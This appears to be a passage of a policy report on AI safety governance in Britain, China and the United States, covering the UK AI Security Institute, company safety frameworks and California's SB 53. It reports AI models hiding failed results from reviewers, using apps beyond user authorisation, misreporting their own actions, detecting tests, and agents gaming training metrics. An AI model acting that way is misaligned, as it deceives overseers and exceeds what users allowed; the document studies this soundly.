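However, the institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot block a release, whatever its tests find. Companies do not tell it how they train their best models. It also cannot certify that a model is safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing is too weak to rule out every risk. The institute keeps many results private, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company acted on them.

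The institute can also lose access to models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Testers who depend on companies' goodwill have a reason to avoid disputes with them, and Irving has acknowledged that this problem is hard to escape in a voluntary system.

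The institute probably has more influence over governments than over companies. By late 2024, the AI Safety Institute had ten equivalents in an international network. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer, who succeeded Sunak in 2024. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), two ministers warned business leaders that new models could find software weaknesses that once only rare experts could. Parliament has had less contact with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

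### A new name, a missing law and three more summits

Safety gradually became a smaller part of the summits that followed. At Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, though 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage AI risks, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI *Action* Summit. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, argued there against heavy regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. India held the AI *Impact* Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and much of it was about economic development.

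The Bletchley signatories had promised little beyond further meetings, so each host could choose the theme. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. These aims are compatible with safety, but they take up time on the programme that could go to it.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or free speech. But in a letter to Parliament, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit.

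A law could have given the institute firmer access. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but no such rules had reached Parliament by January 2025. In mid-2026 Ritchie was still urging the party to deliver, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. TIME suggests that a government might hesitate because Britain has little jurisdiction over American companies, and because those companies can expand or withdraw their operations in an industry that ministers hope will help a weak economy. The promise made it through the first of Kingdon's two windows, the one for commitments, but not the second.

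### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In a September speech at the United Nations, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global principles for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Donald Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

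Burnham went further on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. His main evidence was a letter from the institute's two directors, dated the previous day, which the institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee them, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

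*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the letter's unusually specific figures. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when testers also showed it the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. In 2023 Sunak had relied heavily on what company heads told him. Burnham also consulted Amodei and Hassabis, but he had measurements from his own staff.

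He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails", which are more demanding than the 2023 text.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Recognises problems of control as a risk | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
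| Openness | Encourages companies to be transparent about dangerous capabilities | Developers disclose what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly |
| Checking | Gives developers responsibility for safety, including testing | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Benefits | Favours rules that support innovation | AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors |

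The institute was due to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for cyber defences, testing frontier models and protecting public services. His plans included a cyber security bill but no bill on frontier models.

The compact's greatest difficulty is that it asks more than Bletchley did of governments that may be less willing to give it. China and the United States could both sign the Bletchley Declaration because it required so little. A duty to report incidents would affect American companies directly, and Trump has already said he opposes restraint. Britain could weaken the text until everyone accepts it, but the result might require as little as the Bletchley Declaration did. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit,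 which *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) places in Manchester in November 2027.

The institute's letter shaped what Burnham said that day, since he read its conclusion aloud. He had proposed a global agreement two months earlier, so that idea did not come from the letter. The week before he spoke, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The attack would have pushed any prime minister to speak about AI, but without the letter Burnham might have talked mostly about hackers and much less about AI that builds its own successors.

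### Did the British public drive any of this?

Polling gives little reason to think that voters drove the decisions of 2023. In the survey of British adults described earlier, the largest group considered AI's risks and benefits equal. A government can act on safety when the public holds such views, but it isn't forced to.

The public's worries also only partly matched the government's agenda. The Bletchley signatories mentioned disinformation and cybersecurity, which were among the British public's leading worries in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. But the signatories' emphasis on biotechnology and loss of control came from specialists. If Sunak hoped the agenda would win votes, it did not win enough to prevent his party's landslide defeat in the 2024 election.

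By late 2026 politicians felt that the public mood had changed. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since July. That is an impression rather than a measurement, though an attack that interrupts public services can get people's attention in a way that an open letter cannot. Campaigners also invoked voters when arguing for regulation. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged Britain to lead talks on banning superintelligence, and Ritchie called regulation "good politics". Both argued that voters would benefit from action or reward it, but did not show that voters had demanded it.

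Two days after Burnham's appearance, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. The government would be partly responsible for any later rise in public concern, much as official warnings about OpenClaw may have raised concern in China.

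## Company safety policies in the United States and China

Britain's testers can examine only what AI companies agree to show them, so much of AI safety depends on the rules companies write for themselves. Leading American developers began publishing such rules in 2023 and have since loosened several of them. Most leading Chinese developers have published none, although some became more careful in 2026.

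### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company names an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold at which ordinary precautions would no longer be enough and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company has to add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model's weights. Managers then decide whether to release the model.

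Anthropic (2026) described these as "if-then" commitments when it announced the third version of its policy. The company decides how to respond to a danger before it arises, so nobody has to predict when that will be. It also decides before it has a finished product and a launch date, when it is easier to be cautious.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do. The company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

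Testing is often the hardest step. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that passes a written test may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial finishes.

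### From a researchers' proposal to an industry promise

Outside researchers and company staff developed the idea behind these policies together. In 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should commit in advance to stop if their safeguards fell behind their models' abilities. The team later became the independent evaluator METR. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

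Sixteen companies took up the same idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to state at what point a risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that point, it would not develop or release the model. Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese firm among the 16.

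That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data, be more open and study frontier risks. They did not promise to set danger thresholds or to withhold models that crossed them. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies made further commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

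The Seoul promise was stronger in its wording, but no one enforced it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Z.ai, which had signed at Seoul, still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had none either. The French company Mistral had also signed, and the institute gave it an F for its safety framework and told it to publish a full one. China's most developed framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with Concordia AI in 2025.

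METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) outlines what a full framework would contain. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and included standards for the people who run the tests, monitoring after release, outside assessors and clear responsibility for each risk. A company that wanted to publish a framework could start from this draft.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

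Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. The company's first lapses were minor. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

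In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The same month, it changed the security part of the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with expert knowledge who wanted to steal a model.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change.

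| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No commitment to pause |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Protection required at higher levels of ability | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which AI would double the pace of progress, and no required safety case |
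| Disclosure | Reports on individual models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals |

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping alone. If it paused and its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead, and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also thought that no single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had promised. A RAND report had found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

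The timing is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it removed a requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it. On 10 February, the company wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, it abolished that threshold. This does not prove evasion, since Anthropic had judged that its newest model was still below the threshold and published a report on that model's risk of sabotage anyway.

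The promise had also been weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund note that even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended this to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong recalled that none of the Anthropic employees they had talked to about the policy had described it as conditional on other companies.

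Critics disagree about whether honesty makes up for the loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to release and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable, but he preferred that it do this openly rather than quietly. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more positively, partly because the new reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Still, their concern about the pause seems more serious. A leading company that stopped work would get every government's attention, probably much more than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead.

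Smaller revisions followed. In April Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause. It also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors, to request external review of the risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own commitments.

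### OpenAI's framework and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already revised its risk framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. The revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

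Clauses that let a developer relax its rules when a rival does are reasonable for one company, but they are dangerous if every developer has them, because one careless developer could give all the others an excuse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised,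 and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

The decision shows that safety tests can stop a launch at a leading company, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. An agent that uses apps without permission and misreports what it did is also a bad product. OpenAI's standard evidently allows some deception, because the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still hid failed results from reviewers in the British institute's tests.

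The case also points to a gap in the frameworks. Their thresholds mostly concern what a model is able to do, such as attack a computer network, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. A company could fully comply with an ability threshold and still release a model that routinely deceives its users.

### Letting outsiders in

Companies run most of these tests themselves and decide what to publish about them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it required external review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. It argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

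Independent evaluators got much better access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

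Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things they could not learn from a finished model, such as whether managers ignored warnings. But the companies chose these evaluators and set the terms, so the arrangement has the same weakness as the British institute's voluntary access.

China has no close equivalent. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. They found little public evidence that it could demand to see a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds its own models, so companies that gave it access would be showing their models to a competitor.

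### What Chinese companies do without a published framework

Graylin and colleagues attended China's main AI conference in July 2026 and spoke to people from the country's leading laboratories. They report that the laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, which they already find burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Regulators were still mostly concerned with politically sensitive content. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) cites an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require companies to keep attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

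In August 2026, however, Z.ai took a precaution that went beyond ordinary compliance. Its new model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good at hacking as leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai normally publishes its models' weights, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing these because of the cybersecurity risk. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company limited the most sensitive functions to security partners it had vetted. It also published a record of 2,436 weaknesses it had found in 269 open-source software projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release before.

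Delaying release matters more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. OpenAI can withdraw a model or repair its safeguards after release. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once its weights were public. The delay could give defenders time to fix their software, but it could not keep the model from attackers permanently.

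Other companies made changes soon afterwards. In October AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, and that DeepSeek was trying to stop agents from gaming the measures of success used in their training. Because *anquan* is a broad term, the name of ByteDance's department does not show whether its staff work on dangerous abilities, political content or both. Moonshot's limits are easier to judge because they concern a specific danger that American and British testers also look for.

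Chinese companies often say that they lack the computing power for more safety work. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American export controls on chips leave laboratories with less computing power for testing and give them a reason to cut corners. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, because they want the chips. But the shortage seems real, since Lawfare's contributors heard the same complaint from nearly every AI researcher they met in China. It might explain the limited testing, but not the missing frameworks, since a company needs hardly any computing power to write down what it would do if a test went badly.

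### What independent tests and rankings found

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs one of the country's main testing programmes. Companies register to take part, and CAICT tests their models, issues certificates and publishes results, mostly without names. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models, of which nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

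The detailed figures were worse than "medium" suggests. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted in 53.7% of cases. CAICT found and published weaknesses in the country's best-known models, so it does more than approve whatever companies submit. But because it did not say which two models were high risk, customers could not avoid them and the companies faced little embarrassment.

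CAICT has been slower to examine loss of control. In November 2025 it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and other frontier risks to its benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform assesses Chinese and Western models in the same way. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the platform follows 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The risk index for each area combines a model's capabilities with how well its safeguards work. In May 2026 Concordia reported that protection against misuse was improving while safety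 against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after an update to the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. The indices can rise when models become more capable even if their safeguards stay the same, so the increase does not necessarily mean that companies became careless.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

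| Company | Overall | Testing for risks | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded the previous winter, four did worse overall and only Meta did better.

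The index rewards publication, so a company that tests thoroughly but says little about it will get a low grade. This puts Chinese firms at a disadvantage, but two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba, still finished ahead of xAI and Mistral overall and ahead of Meta on current harms. The reviewers attributed much of the Chinese firms' rating to regulation in China rather than to leadership by the companies. The grades also partly measure agreement with the institute's campaigns, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement.

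### What moves companies

Some companies acted early because of what they believed about AI. Anthropic published its policy when no law required one, and employees of frontier companies later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories tend to describe artificial general intelligence more modestly, as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Developers who think of it this way have less reason to write rules about losing control of it.

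Employees do not always press for stricter rules. Karnofsky, who had worried about catastrophic AI risk for years before he joined Anthropic, spent about a year pushing to replace its hard commitments. In mid-February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week. Eight days later, Anthropic published the version of its safety policy without a promise to pause. It had been preparing the rewrite for so long that a few departures could hardly have stopped it.

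Staff can have more influence if they can report a broken promise without losing their jobs. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and expanded its reporting channels in 2026. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company, and found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. Employees in China may also have little legal protection. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that scholars had proposed whistleblower protections in their draft of a national AI law, but China has not passed such a law.

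Customers can push developers toward stricter or looser safeguards. Businesses want agents that stay within their permissions, which helps to explain OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer that blocks too much can lose legitimate customers to one that blocks less. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a breach in 2026, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

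Governments can change a company's plans more directly. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the American government asked it to. Lawsuits work more slowly and mostly concern harm that has already happened. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. These claims give OpenAI a much stronger reason to protect children than to prepare for biological weapons.

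In China, the state's wishes probably matter most. Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance all made their changes within about three months, while Beijing was introducing export controls on AI and discussing its dangers with the United States. The companies' leaders may have wanted to act before officials told them to. They may also have been reacting to their own models, which had become good enough at hacking to worry them, and the timing fits both explanations.

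### Would companies have done the same without the pledges?

Much of the record fits the sceptical view that companies promise only what they already intend to do. The Chinese pledge of 2024 committed companies to safety teams and tests that they already needed in some form to satisfy the CAC. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped promises it had not yet had to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions, so crossing a threshold need not affect a release.

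Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are the best evidence that a published safety policy can change what a company does. Anthropic published a requirement for these safeguards in 2023 and introduced safeguards that met it in 2025. It says that the need to comply led it to develop more accurate filters. It also introduced the safeguards while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, when it could have used that doubt as a reason to wait. This account is Anthropic's own, and a company whose founders feared such weapons might have built some kind of filter anyway. But the work would have been easier to postpone without a published standard.

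A company can also act cautiously without a framework, as Z.ai did when it delayed GLM-5.3. A written policy therefore seems neither necessary for caution nor enough to guarantee it. It probably helps companies take precautions sooner and more effectively when those precautions don't threaten their competitive position. When a precaution could make a company fall behind its competitors, as a unilateral pause might, companies have tended to rewrite the policy.

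The pledges may have had their largest effect outside the companies. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the early frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require large developers to publish their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now explains how the company meets such legal duties, while its older framework covers practices that go beyond them. OpenAI can revise the older framework whenever it likes, but it would have to persuade legislators to change the law.

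## California's frontier AI law: expert report, public support and industry money

California was the first American state to make frontier safety frameworks a legal requirement. Famous scientists supported its first attempt, SB 1047, and most polls showed public support, but the governor vetoed the bill. The second, SB 53, required much less and became law a year later, after experts chosen by the governor issued a report.

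### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied mainly to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No model then on the market was known to have used that much computation.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection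 for employees who reported dangers.

Liability caused the most argument. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and the state's attorney general could sue those who did not. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations 30%. For a model above the threshold, the 10% maximum came to at least $10 million. In August 2024 Wiener softened the bill, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, removing a proposed state agency, criminal penalties for lying to it, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

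### Divided scientists and contradictory polls

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047 and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Yann LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition. Li argued that developers would stop publishing their models' weights if they were responsible for what other people did with modified versions, and that this would hurt universities and start-ups. Ng wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Researchers broadly agreed that safety deserved more attention, but they disagreed about who should be liable for harm.

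Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and eight other California Democrats in Congress also objected. But Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour, including some whose employers opposed it.

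Both sides also cited polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed Californians three times that summer and found between 59% and 70% in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. The institute told respondents that the law would require safety tests and hold developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. The Chamber told them that state bureaucrats could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave California. The Chamber's question was more misleading, since few small start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. But a gap of at least 31 points also suggests that most respondents knew little about SB 1047 and were reacting to the summary they were given. They did support safety testing in general, but they did not have a settled opinion about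 this bill.

### The veto of September 2024

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that a small, specialised model might be just as harmful as a large one, so a law aimed at large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for high-risk decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

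Taken literally, these are reasons for a broader law, which the companies lobbying Newsom did not want. Earlier that month he had said publicly that he worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry, especially on open-source developers, and that seems closer to the real cause. AI companies are an important source of tax revenue for California, and their threat to leave was at least worth considering. Voters had little influence over him on this issue, because he could not run for governor again and few of them would have chosen a candidate for any office because of this bill.

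### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, would help the state develop better rules. He also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, who leads the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley.

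The group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. It took no position on any bill. It drew much of its argument from history, noting that tobacco companies had known more about the dangers of their product than the public did. It concluded that governments should make companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". It also said that evidence that AI might help with biological and chemical weapons had grown in the three months since the draft.

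Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. After the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Subject | What the working group recommended | What SB 53 requires | Outcome |
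|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Disclosure of safety practices, testing, security, data sources and effects on society | A published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Adopted for safety, dropped for data sources |
| Outside checks | Independent assessments, and legal protection for researchers who test models | Developers say how far they use outside assessors | Weakened, and legal protection dropped |
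| Incidents | A reporting system run by government | Reports to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Protection, possibly for contractors as well as employees | Protection for employees who work on serious risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Adopted in narrower form |
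| Who is covered | Thresholds that combine computing power with other measures | More than 10²⁶ operations, and for the heaviest duties yearly revenue above $500 million | Partly adopted |

SB 53's most useful feature is that large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If they do not, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as the company did in February 2026.

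The law departs most from the experts' advice by not requiring audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. Without audits, the state mostly has to trust developers and can verify little, although the group's principle was "trust but verify". The $1 million fine is also small for these companies, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold.

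### How much of SB 53 came from the experts?

Wiener added the main transparency duties within weeks of the report's publication and credited the working group, which supports the idea that the report influenced the law. The match in content is weaker evidence than the table suggests. SB 1047 had already required developers to publish a safety protocol, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, so none of SB 53's three main duties originated with the working group.

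Something like SB 53 might also have passed without the report. Several of the companies the bill covers already published frameworks, and the European Union was asking for similar documents. Because SB 53 mostly required companies to continue what they were doing, they had much less reason to oppose it than they had to oppose SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote.

The report probably mattered most to Newsom. He had said publicly that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, so signing a similar bill a year later would have been awkward without a new justification. The report gave him one, and it came from his own appointees, one of whom had opposed SB 1047. The experts seem to have had influence less by offering new ideas than by making it politically safer for Newsom to sign a bill based on old ones.

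### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, had kept more of SB 1047's approach. Their version prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of the text with language from California's law. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a few stricter rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and will be overseen by a new office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

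California's law therefore spread quickly, but it also led to a stronger bill being weakened to match it. Companies had argued that they could not follow 50 different sets of rules. Copying California's law partly addressed that complaint, but it did not end the campaign to stop states from regulating AI at all.

### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a version of the ban to federal money for broadband. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and attorneys general from both parties also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz and then abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove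 the ban from the bill.

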